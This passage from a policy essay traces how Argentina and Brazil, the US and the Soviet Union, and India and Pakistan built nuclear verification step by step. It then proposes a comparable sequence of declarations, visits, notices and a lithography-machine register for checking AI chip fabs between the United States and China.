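The IAEA uses the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards, to help detect secret plants. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997, after Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside inspected plants. A country that accepts the protocol must report on uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit such places at short notice and take environmental samples. The protocol would cover several things the SCCC misses, including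 the centrifuge factories that Marzo expected both governments to keep closed.

By the end of 2024, about 140 countries had signed an Additional Protocol with the IAEA, but Argentina and Brazil had not. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy rules out any new restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers make progress on disarming. This position reflects the old complaint about unequal treatment, but Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge and submarine technology. Argentina has objected less strongly and has mostly acted in line with Brazil.

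Argentina and Brazil have lost little trade by refusing the Additional Protocol. In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, made the protocol a condition for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but included an exception. NTI describes the exception as recognizing the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the protocol. The wording reproduced by EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank, is narrower. It requires a buyer to have a protocol or, "pending this", appropriate safeguards agreements that include a regional accounting system. The suppliers therefore treated ABACC as a stopgap, but they set no deadline, so in practice the exception can last indefinitely.

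ABACC has adopted some similar methods at declared sites. In 2024 its inspectors made 17 unannounced inspections and took 56 environmental samples, which can reveal particles of uranium enriched further than the operator has declared. These measures make it hard to hide higher enrichment at a declared plant, but they are unlikely to detect a second plant elsewhere unless traces or people move between the two.

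### The screens at Resende

The best-known dispute between Brazil and the IAEA concerned a declared plant. Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges the navy had developed. In early 2004 it became public that Brazil had put the centrifuges behind panels and would not let IAEA inspectors see them. The government said it was protecting a valuable design.

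An inspector can measure the uranium hexafluoride entering a centrifuge hall, and the enriched product and depleted waste leaving it, without seeing a centrifuge. Measurements at the pipes show how much went in, how much came out and how far the plant enriched it. But an inspector who sees only the outer pipes might miss an extra connection inside that would allow higher enrichment, so the IAEA wanted to see more of the equipment.

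Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise in late 2004. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered, but inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around them. The IAEA got most of what it needed to check the connections, and Brazil kept its rotor design secret, much as Brazil and Argentina had both kept design details secret when they first showed each other their plants. The plant opened in 2006.

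The Quadripartite Agreement provides for a Liaison Committee of the four parties to discuss such problems at least once a year. NTI records its ninth meeting in June 2003 and its tenth in December 2008, so it apparently did not meet for more than five years, including the whole dispute over Resende. Lower-level officials kept talking, and a technical subcommittee met in Vienna in September 2004. The Liaison Committee now meets more regularly and held its 24th meeting in Rio on 3 November 2026.

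By the end of 2024, all three of Brazil's enrichment sites were under regular safeguards. ABACC has also made sampling less intrusive by developing a method that captures uranium hexafluoride on alumina pellets, so inspectors no longer have to ship the corrosive gas to a laboratory. The American standards body ASTM certified the method in 2019, and inspectors first used it in a routine inspection in 2024.

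### Submarine fuel

Brazil's submarine programme raises a harder problem, because the agreements allow a country to take submarine fuel out of normal inspection. Under the annex to the Guadalajara treaty, ABACC's inspections, its access to records and the usual reports stop while material is allocated to propulsion, and ABACC records only the total amount and composition. Normal checks resume when the material returns to other uses.

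The Quadripartite Agreement has a similar exception in Article 13. To use it, a country must inform the IAEA, promise not to use the fuel for explosives, and agree on when the special procedures begin and end. The country does not need the IAEA's approval for the project or have to share military secrets with it.

A submarine core containing 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 15 per cent would hold 150 kg of uranium-235, or two significant quantities, and might stay out of inspectors' reach for years. A country that wanted a bomb would still have to remove the fuel, process it and enrich it further, but inspectors would have little chance of noticing the removal.

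The Guadalajara annex suspends checks while the material is "allocated" to propulsion, whereas Article 13 applies "only while the nuclear material is used" for it. Fuel waiting in a naval store is allocated but not yet in use, so the two texts could start the exception at different times. If it began at the fuel factory, inspectors could lose sight of the material for much longer than if it began when the navy loaded a sealed core into the submarine.

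This question was theoretical for a long time. In October 2009 Brazil told ABACC and the IAEA that it planned to finish an 11-megawatt prototype reactor by 2014 and have a submarine in service by 2021, but it missed both dates. In June 2022 the IAEA announced that Brazil had opened formal talks on the special procedures, which were still going on in 2025. No country without nuclear weapons had used such an exception before, so Brazil's terms are likely to influence what others ask for, starting with Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States.

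## Why the steps continued, and what happened between other rivals

By the end of 1988 Argentina and Brazil had a declaration, a permanent committee and three presidential visits to sensitive plants, but neither had agreed to any inspections. They could have stopped there. Carasales thinks that visits create temporary confidence, which fades unless a system of control follows. By the end of 1991 the two countries had such a system, and scholars still disagree about why.

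Part of the disagreement is over whether the visits built enough trust for the two governments to accept inspections, or whether the visits were possible because the governments already had little fear of each other. This matters to anyone hoping to copy the sequence, because if the governments had little fear to begin with, two real enemies could take the same steps and gain much less from them.

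### How much the two countries feared each other

Spektor divides the scholars into two camps. He cites João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan for the first, which describes a security dilemma, in which two countries arm out of fear of each other although neither wants to attack. Resende-Santos wrote in 2002 that each country wanted nuclear technology as "an insurance policy against the other's nuclear ambitions". On this account, the danger passed because Argentina could no longer compete. Argentina nearly fought Chile in 1978, lost a war to Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and went through an economic crisis that left its nuclear programme short of money. Brazil also had troubles but kept working on enrichment. Kupchan concluded in 2010 that a weakened Argentina needed to accommodate its neighbour.

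The other camp thinks the old political rivalry never became a nuclear one. James Doyle, who edited a book on nuclear safeguards in 2008, wrote that the two countries' "security concerns about each other were never overriding". Spektor, Nicholas Wheeler and Dani Nedal agree. In a chapter of the book edited by Mallea and colleagues, they compared the witnesses' memories with declassified cables and found no evidence that Argentina's enrichment success had alarmed Brazilian officials. Spektor adds that by 1984 Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy.

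The second camp has the better evidence, but there was still a low level of fear. A Brazilian air force plane circled Pilcaniyeu in October 1985, and officials in Brasília worried about "relative parity". Spektor's accounts differ on how Brazil reacted to Argentina's announcement in 1983. In his paper, he writes that Brazil's leaders did not find Argentine progress worrying enough to need a targeted response. In the joint chapter, he and his co-authors write that Brazil's nuclear establishment doubled its efforts at Aramar. Both could be true if the presidents were not afraid but the heads of the laboratories hated being behind.

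Carasales describes a rivalry of this kind, in which the main motive was to keep up with a competitor. The IAEA's board reserves a seat for the country in each region with the most advanced nuclear technology. Argentina and Brazil both wanted Latin America's seat, and the agency could not decide between them, so they took turns under a gentlemen's agreement.

Kupchan's explanation fits the dates less well. The two countries signed their first nuclear agreement in 1980, two years before the Falklands defeat, and Argentine officials had been interested in mutual inspections since 1977. Brazil was not obviously strong either, since its generals faced rising inflation and foreign debt and were losing control of the country. But the explanation does account for why Argentina usually made the proposals and Brazil usually put them off, since a country that expects to fall behind has a reason to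 want rules early.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

Low fear cannot be the whole explanation, because the level of fear changed little between 1977 and 1991 while the pace of cooperation changed a great deal. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits the last years of military rule, the Alfonsín and Sarney years, and the start of the Menem and Collor years.

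| Explanation | 1977–80 | 1985–88 | 1990–91 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A weakened Argentina | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Little fear of the neighbour's programme | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resentment of American policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Civilian leaders asserting control | No | Partly | Yes |
| Shrinking budgets | No | Partly | Yes |
| Ties among technicians | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Trust between presidents | Partly | Yes | No |

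Resentment of the United States explains very well why the cooperation began. Carter's government was denying both countries fuel and technology, and the 1980 agreement followed within three years. Spektor adds that both countries resented the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tried to join or weaken it, so their diplomats had to exchange information and work out common positions. But resentment cannot explain why the two governments accepted full-scope safeguards in 1990 and 1991, after years of helping each other refuse them.

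By then Menem had decided to align Argentina closely with Washington. Carasales doubts that American pressure was decisive, but writes that some difficult steps were easier to take because the government knew Washington would welcome them. Ornstein gives American pressure more weight. Menem's foreign ministers, Domingo Cavallo and Guido Di Tella, were so keen to please that Di Tella spoke of "carnal relations" with the United States. According to Ornstein, the head of the Argentine team at the safeguards talks rushed everyone so much that he annoyed his own delegation and the Brazilians. One of the Brazilians drew the IAEA's negotiator, Mohamed ElBaradei, as a camel, with the Argentine on his back urging him on.

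Castro Neves described a more pragmatic calculation in Brazil. The Cold War had given countries like his some room for manoeuvre, he said, but once it ended they were better off adapting to the winning side. American pressure thus brought Argentina and Brazil together in the late 1970s because both wanted to resist it, and again in 1990 because both wanted to satisfy it.

Cooperation began under military rule. Generals signed the 1980 agreement, and Brazil's last military government first suggested a joint declaration. Civilian rule mattered more for the later steps. Spektor thinks that Alfonsín and Sarney used their nuclear declarations partly to claim control over programmes the military had run. Sarney, who had not been elected president, only partly succeeded. Collor, who had been, ended the secret programme within a year. But having a civilian president was not enough to ensure fast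 progress. The witnesses in Rio doubted that cooperation would have moved as quickly if Tancredo Neves had lived to take office, because he was more suspicious of Argentina than Sarney was.

When the generals began talking, both nuclear programmes were still growing, but by the mid-1980s money was short. Alfonsín's party considered nuclear power risky and unnecessary and cut the atomic energy commission's funds. Menem and Collor both won elections in 1989 on promises to control inflation, and their finance ministries saw the nuclear programmes as an expense that also deterred foreign investors. The lack of money limited cooperation too. By the 1990s technicians were meeting in the border towns of Foz do Iguaçu and Puerto Iguazú because there was no money for international travel. The joint breeder reactor project ended for lack of funds, while inspections survived partly because they cost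 little.

The technicians had been in touch longest. Castro Madero and Hervásio Carvalho, who headed the two nuclear commissions in the late 1970s, knew each other from the IAEA's board, and Ornstein thought their friendship helped produce the 1980 agreements. But friendly contacts had achieved little before that. Mallea and colleagues found four failed attempts to draft a nuclear agreement between 1967 and 1979, three by Brazil and one by Argentina. Brazil did not learn of Pilcaniyeu through these contacts either. The contacts probably helped the specialists who drafted the common accounting rules in 1990, but those specialists were working at their governments' request.

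Spektor, Wheeler and Nedal emphasize the personal trust between Alfonsín and Sarney, although the two presidents had no common language and were in touch only occasionally. Ornstein saw only "pure and cold protocol" between Menem and Collor, yet those two presidents went from common accounting rules to a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in just over a year. The binding steps did not depend on the presidents liking each other, but the earlier friendship may still have helped, since Menem and Collor inherited a working committee and a habit of consultation.

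Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, wrote in 2014 that the new nuclear arrangements were "more a symptom than a cause" of the growing trust. Spektor, Wheeler and Nedal broadly agree, but they insist that leaders could have chosen rivalry at several points and did not. Hymans seems right about the 1980s, because Brazil had little fear of Pilcaniyeu even before Sarney visited it. But the two governments needed the inspections mainly to convince outsiders.

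In Spektor's view, the inspections help to manage suspicion but have not ended it. He cites a December 2009 American embassy cable in which Argentine officials discussed what they would do if Brazil left ABACC or developed the capacity to build a weapon. They said they would demonstrate Argentina's own nuclear ability with an advanced peaceful project, and mentioned a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

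### Carasales's warning

All this makes Argentina and Brazil an easy case. Carasales cautioned against treating them as a model for the Koreas, India and Pakistan or the Middle East. The two countries had not fought each other since the 1820s, and their nuclear talks were one part of a wider settlement that covered trade and much else. He wrote that nuclear confidence between countries "seems highly improbable" when almost everything else points to enmity. But he added that modest nuclear progress might gradually improve security and so make other cooperation easier.

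He also thought such an exercise would probably fail if a country was reluctant to open particular sites. His own case counts against this, because Brazil's denials about Cachimbo did not stop the cooperation. Testing his main warning requires looking at more hostile pairs of countries.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. More than a decade later, the United States had still not ratified it. According to *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, the negotiators had relied on seismology to verify the limit, but critics now argued that distant seismometers could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

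In July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he was suspending Soviet nuclear tests. This was the kind of unilateral gesture that Osgood had recommended, but President Ronald Reagan's administration opposed a complete test ban and went on testing.

Private scientists then took up the idea. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, describes how his employer, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed monitoring stations near the main American and Soviet nuclear test sites. Cochran presented the plan in Moscow on 22 May 1986. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, got his government's approval and signed an agreement six days later. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an export licence in little more than a week.

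The first station was running on 9 July. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called it the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site, although Cochran puts the stations about 200 kilometres from the site. By the end of August there were three stations, all in Kazakhstan, run jointly by Soviet and American seismologists.

At first the teams used surface seismometers and battery-powered recorders, mostly on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Then they spent more than $600,000 on better equipment, including sensors for boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep in granite, where there is less noise. They wanted to know how far high-frequency waves travelled through the local rock, because a country might hide a small test by muffling its signal in a large underground cavity. One study had estimated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union,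 could detect muffled tests down to about one kiloton. The early data were consistent with the study's assumptions, but Charles Archambeau, who co-wrote the study, also led the project's seismic research.

The stations also helped with the 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the strength of the waves that reach them. The rock deep beneath the Kazakh site absorbs less of the wave than the rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet test looks bigger from a distance than an American test of the same yield. Suppose the measured magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and the Kazakh rock adds 0.3 to the reading. An analyst who ignores this will overestimate the yield by a factor of

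10^(0.3 / 0.75) = 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5

and will mistake a legal test of 100 kilotons for an illegal one of 250. Cochran argues that errors of this kind lay behind American accusations that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. The new stations made it possible to measure the effect directly. A wave loses the same share of its strength in either direction along the same path, and the American government knew the yields of its own tests, so it could compare them with the signals that arrived in Kazakhstan.

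Both governments restricted the project. After the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every test, shut down the instruments and sealed them. He returned the day after the test, but bringing the scientists back took time, and the stations were off for about half of the next two months. Cochran thought this did little harm, because the project was meant to detect secret tests and the NRDC was now getting advance notice of the others. His argument holds for an experiment, but under a real test ban, a host that could switch off the stations could also hide a test, though it would no longer have an excuse for switching them off.

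The American restrictions were harder to get around. In July 1986 Cochran expected a Soviet team in Nevada by November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The Reagan administration told the Soviet seismologists that they could visit the proposed station sites only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. They refused, so their visas allowed them seven days. They spent that time in California, choosing Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps. American seismologists put up temporary stations in Nevada without them in February 1987.

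### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

The Americans wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX, a method that measures the shock wave close to the explosion. Engineers run a cable down a hole near the bomb and send electrical pulses along it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the changing echo shows how fast the wave is moving. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that the wave's initial speed increases with the yield.

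Soviet experts accepted that a country could use CORRTEX on its own tests but doubted it would work on a rival's. The visitor needs to know the type of rock and the exact position of the cable relative to the bomb, and depends on the host for some of this information. Cochran, who agreed with them, writes that without good information the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. With an error of up to a factor of two, a test measured at 150 kilotons could actually have been anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons.

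The two governments decided to settle the argument by experiment. At the Washington summit of December 1987, they agreed to design a joint test of verification methods, with one nuclear explosion at each country's site, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* traces the idea to talks between senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories, whom their governments had sent to Geneva that year. The foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988.

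The first explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Specialists from both countries measured the yield on site each time. On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). "Nonintrusiveness" overstates the case, because the method puts foreign technicians a few tens of metres from where a bomb will go off. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* calls it more intrusive than seismology.

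Seismic measurement also worked well. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used existing calibration curves to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, well below the limit.

The experiment tested the instruments and gave the two sides practice in working at each other's most secret sites, but it could not resolve the Soviet objection about cheating, because both hosts were cooperating. Several participants thought the practice mattered more than the instrument tests. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. Participants in a famous experiment may be inclined to remember it that way, but the two countries' weapons scientists had never worked together before.

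In June 1990 George Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol to the 1974 treaty. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each side could measure the explosion at the other's test site with a method like CORRTEX and record it at seismic stations inside the other's territory. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to check the rock. The treaty entered into force that December, after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test, so the Americans never used their new right to measure Soviet explosions on site.

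### What the Soviet case does to the warning

At first, these events seem to contradict Carasales. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies on almost every subject in 1986, yet American scientists were able to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* (The Soviet-American Project), conclude that private organizations can achieve what politicians cannot.

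That is true of the stations themselves, but the project did not win over the Reagan administration, which obstructed it throughout the period Cochran's account covers. It also did not clearly lead to the 1988 experiment, which came out of official talks, involved different scientists and used the method the Americans had been promoting all along. The private project may still have helped by showing that the Soviet government would let foreigners in, and the two countries' 1990 protocol did include seismic stations on each other's territory.

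By the time the American and Soviet governments cooperated, their wider relationship had improved. In December 1987 they signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and inspectors were already visiting missile bases on both sides when the first joint test took place. This official cooperation fits Carasales's warning fairly well, but it suggests that relations need to improve less than he implied. The two countries were not friends in 1988 and had nothing like the trade agreements that accompanied the South American talks, but their leaders wanted a particular treaty to work and a technical dispute stood in the way.

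### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan have taken the same small step every year for more than three decades, telling each other where their nuclear facilities are. They do this under an agreement of 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) reproduces the text, which has three articles. Article I forbids any action aimed at damaging a nuclear facility in the other country. Article II requires each side to give the other the latitude and longitude of its nuclear facilities every 1 January, and whenever there is a change. Article III deals with ratification.

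On paper this went further than Argentina and Brazil had gone by then. It was a binding treaty and required regular information about where the plants were, which the South American declaration of 1985 did not. It also grew out of much greater fear. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor in Iraq, and Pakistan worried that its own plants might be next. In 1984 Pakistan reportedly received intelligence of a joint Indian and Israeli plan to attack its enrichment plant at Kahuta. India worried about the F-16 fighters Pakistan had bought from the United States.

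India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, also made a friendly gesture by inviting Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, to the opening of a nuclear reactor in December 1985, just after Alfonsín and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu. No series of visits to sensitive plants followed, and an enormous Indian military exercise the next winter revived Pakistan's fear of an attack on its nuclear facilities.

The two countries first exchanged lists on 1 January 1992. The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) announced that day that each government had given its list to the other's diplomats, at the same time in Islamabad and New Delhi. The exchange went ahead even though relations had been frozen since four days of fighting in May 2025, according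 to RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026).

Nobody checks the lists, and the public cannot see them. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* records that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete. In *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, Dalton (2017) found that Indian and Pakistani analysts consistently call the lists incomplete, and some suggest that each country has left out one enrichment plant. He thinks both countries almost certainly leave out the places where they keep nuclear weapons.

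The agreement gives them little reason to do otherwise. Article I protects any nuclear facility, listed or not. Declaring a secret site therefore adds no legal protection, except that an attacker could no longer claim it did not know, and it gives the rival's air force the coordinates. This weakens Dalton's argument that in theory the more open country gains because its rival will not attack the plants it has declared.

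Dalton concludes that the exchange has become merely symbolic. He proposes extending the ban to large dams and having the two governments warn each other of terrorist threats to protected sites. Akhtar and Neog, who work in Pakistan and India respectively, reply that the agreement has lasted because it requires so little, and that adding to it might break it. They are probably right about why it has lasted, but its effect is harder to judge, since neither country may have wanted to bomb a reactor in the first place.

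The agreement has not led to inspections, and enmity is only part of the reason. Gandhi and his Pakistani counterpart, Benazir Bhutto, had promised not to bomb each other's plants, and everyone would know if either country broke that promise. The yearly exchange of lists therefore created no pressure to admit inspectors. By contrast, a promise to use a plant only for peaceful purposes, or to keep a test below 150 kilotons, means little unless someone can measure what happens there. Argentina and Brazil exchanged lists of their plants too, in January 1991, but by then they had already agreed to inspect each other's records.

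## A sequence of steps for chip factories

India and Pakistan's first promise put neither country under pressure to admit inspectors, and the choice of first promise matters for chip factories too. If the United States and China promised to use AI responsibly, nobody could say what an inspector should look for. If they instead promised to make AI chips only in fabs they had declared to each other, each would have to hand over a list of its fabs and would soon want to know whether the other's list was complete.

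Published plans tend to start with steps other than fab visits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt work towards AI that far outperforms humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects such AI to cause human extinction. An appendix sketches how the two countries might reach such a treaty, a path they call hypothetical rather than a recommendation. The two countries' leaders first issue a declaration on responsible AI. The governments then exchange confidential yearly reports, including the locations of data centres, and warn each other before training large AI models. They negotiate monitoring of chip production only later, with no fab visits before then. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,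 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also leaves trial inspections, in this case of data centres, until its fifth phase. It notes that Soviet objections to inspections were an obstacle to arms control.

Argentina and Brazil did things in a different order, with visits to sensitive plants years before they exchanged lists. The table follows their sequence.

| South American step | Counterpart for fabs | Handed over | What the rival learns | What stays hidden |
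| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration, 1985 | Leaders promise to make AI chips only in declared fabs | A public promise | Which fabs and chips the promise covers | Everything inside the fabs |
| Working group | Diplomats, export-licensing officials and fab engineers meet regularly | Answers to routine questions | Who decides, and what they object to | Whatever officials decline to discuss |
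| Technicians' visits | Engineers tour one fab on each side | A guided look | Machines, floor area, power and gas supply | Recipes, yields, customers, other fabs |
| Presidents' visits | Leaders tour the same fabs | A public endorsement | That the leader can get the doors opened | Almost everything technical |
| Ricupero's letter, 1987 | Notice of new fabs, processes and machine types | A date and a short description | A new capability, before the press reports it | How it works, and how well |
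| Exchange of lists, 1991 | A common register of lithography machines | Model, serial number, place and upgrades of each machine | An upper limit on production | What the machines print, and undeclared machines |
| Inspections by ABACC and the IAEA | Inspections by right | Access to any declared fab on agreed terms | Whether the declarations are true | Recipes, designs and undeclared fabs |

### The declaration and the working group

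Each government would give up little at present by promising to have no secret fabs, because it probably could not build one for the most advanced AI chips anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that such a plant is too large and too complex for anyone to build covertly today. The 1985 declaration conceded nothing new either, but it still produced a working group.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves much for the group to define. It counts a chip as "advanced" if a fab makes it with a 28-nanometre process or anything newer, but it defers the precise definition of an AI chip, the definition of a chip production facility and the monitoring methods to annexes that do not yet exist. Engineers from both countries could start writing those annexes before anyone agrees to be inspected. Argentine and Brazilian specialists did similar work in 1990.

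Licensing officials should be in the group from the first meeting, because in 1984 agencies that became involved late blocked a draft by diplomats. They are also needed because US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. A presentation by SEMI (2026), the chip equipment industry's trade association, lists "facility tours that involve visual inspections" among the ways this can happen, so a fab in Arizona might need a licence before a Chinese engineer could look at its machines.

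### What visitors can see in a fab

A fab prints chips in a clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. The lithography area has yellow lighting because bluer light would spoil the coating on the wafers. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, so an engineer who walks through the whole area can count the machines, note the models, and tell from the floor area how many more would fit.

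Power and gas supplies provide a second estimate of the number of EUV machines. Each machine draws roughly a megawatt and needs a constant flow of hydrogen, which helps to keep tin from the light source off its mirrors. If the hydrogen plant could supply ten machines and the hosts show four, the visitor has good reason to ask about the difference. Electricity records alone are less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs alongside smelters, paper mills and chemical plants as steady users of power, so an analyst with only those records could not easily identify a fab.

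Counting older machines reveals less about what a fab can make. The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been testing whether a DUV machine designed for 28-nanometre chips can make 7-nanometre ones. An American visitor to a Chinese "28-nanometre" fab could count every machine correctly and still not know which chips the fab made. An old American fab would be a safe choice for a first visit because Chinese visitors would learn little there, but an old Chinese fab might be what the Americans wanted to see.

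The hosts would mainly conceal three things from visitors: process recipes, yields, and customers' names and designs. A process recipe is the set of temperatures, gas flows, light doses and timings that turns a blank wafer into chips, and it takes years to develop. The yield is the share of chips that work. Customers' names and designs appear on wafer labels and on the masks, the patterned plates that carry each circuit.

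A host may reasonably want to keep its yield secret, but a visitor needs it to estimate how many working chips a factory makes. A standard wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI dies, the individual chips cut from it. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process yields as little as 20 per cent. At that rate 10,000 wafers give 120,000 working dies, and at 80 per cent they give 480,000. A visitor who knew the exact number of wafers could still be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of four. The two governments might have to exchange yields confidentially, in broad ranges, long before they were ready to exchange more precise figures.

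A leader's visit would force the owner, the licensing office and the security services to agree on a route and a date, and a leader who had accepted such an invitation would find it awkward to refuse the host a visit in return. The leaders themselves would learn very little from walking round. A party of a hundred, like the one Sarney took to Pilcaniyeu, would probably have to look through a window, because people shed dust. Engineers should ideally go first, so that someone in the leader's party could tell whether many of the machines had been removed since the engineers' visit.

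### Covers, escorts and gates

Inspectors have long done their work without being allowed to see everything. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mentions several methods from nuclear weapons inspections. The host can limit access, put a shroud over an object, or let inspectors weigh it and measure its outside instead of looking at it directly. Brazil similarly hid the centrifuges at Resende but let inspectors see the pipes.

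The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules, called "managed access", for inspections at short notice. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion behind the inspection, which keeps it from covering whatever it likes.

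Escorts stay with the inspectors throughout. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), the host's escorts also took any photographs the inspectors asked for, so the inspectors got their evidence without operating a camera themselves.

In a fab, the hosts could switch off the screens, turn the labels on wafer carriers to the wall and lock the masks away, and visitors could still count the machines. If the hosts closed off a whole bay, visitors could measure it from outside and ask to see its power and gas connections, which would show whether a lithography machine could be running inside. Visitors should help choose the route, or the visit could reveal as little as the American attaché's tour of Pilcaniyeu.

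Inspectors can also stay outside and watch the gate. Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari open *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* with this example. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for watching fabs, and report that the protocol let inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. Fabs would be much harder to watch this way. Inspectors looking for missiles could ignore cars, but a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which hold about 1,500 of the largest AI dies, fits in the boot of a car.

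### Notice of new capabilities

In 1987 Brazil gave Argentina less than a day's notice that it could enrich uranium. Chip factories should allow much longer notice. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that chips from a new production line take over a year to reach shops after the lithography machine arrives. A government that told its rival when the machine arrived would give about a year's notice before the new line affected the market, without revealing how the process worked.

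Useful triggers would be the start of construction at a new fab, the first production with a new process and the first use of a new type of machine. The last is the closest equivalent of Brazil's announcement, because a Chinese-made EUV machine would end China's dependence on a foreign supplier. It is also the event a government would most want to keep secret. The staged plan by Scher and colleagues provides for advance notice of big training runs and deployments but not of new chipmaking capabilities. This omission is unfortunate, because a fab takes years to build while a training run takes months.

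### A register of lithography machines

The IAEA asks nuclear plants for itemized lists of their material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests an equivalent "hardware inventory report" for data centres but rates its feasibility as low, because it would need a central authority with the power to demand it. That rating seems too pessimistic for a register shared by two governments, because Argentina and Brazil exchanged lists of their plants and stocks eighteen months before ABACC's secretariat started work.

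The register would be short. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, are the more capable type of DUV machine. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives total sales of 535 systems, so a register of only these two types would leave out about two-thirds of them. The register would need to include DUV machines because ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, and an EUV-only register would have no Chinese entries.

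The accounting resembles the balance for a uranium plant. In a hypothetical example, the supplier's records show 120 machines delivered to a country, the country has declared 5 of them retired, and inspectors find 112. That leaves 3 machines unaccounted for.

120 − 5 − 112 = 3 machines missing

A shortage of 3 kg of uranium may be only measurement error. Chip-making machines have serial numbers and weigh more than a hundred tonnes, so a count that comes up three short means that three machines are missing. There may still be an innocent explanation. The machines could be in crates, in a research laboratory or on their way to another country, or the owner may have stripped them for spare parts. The five retired machines need checking too, because if they were running somewhere along with the missing three, the hidden total would be eight.

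To see why three machines matter, suppose each exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 75 per cent of the time in a 30-day month, and each wafer needs 20 exposures on this type of machine.

200 × 720 × 0.75 ÷ 20 = 5,400 wafers a month

Three machines could then handle 16,200 wafers a month. At 60 dies a wafer, half of them working, they would produce nearly 490,000 AI dies a month, enough to reach Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million in a little over three months. This is an upper limit, because the cheat would also need a building full of etching, coating and measuring equipment, as well as memory and packaging.

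Some published figures raise the result and others lower it. Van Gerven reports in the Dutch magazine Bits&Chips that ASML's NXE:3800E processes over 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model. ASML told investors that most of the standard EUV machines it sold in 2025 were the newer model, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Both speeds are for a certain dose of light, and a process that needs more light runs slower.

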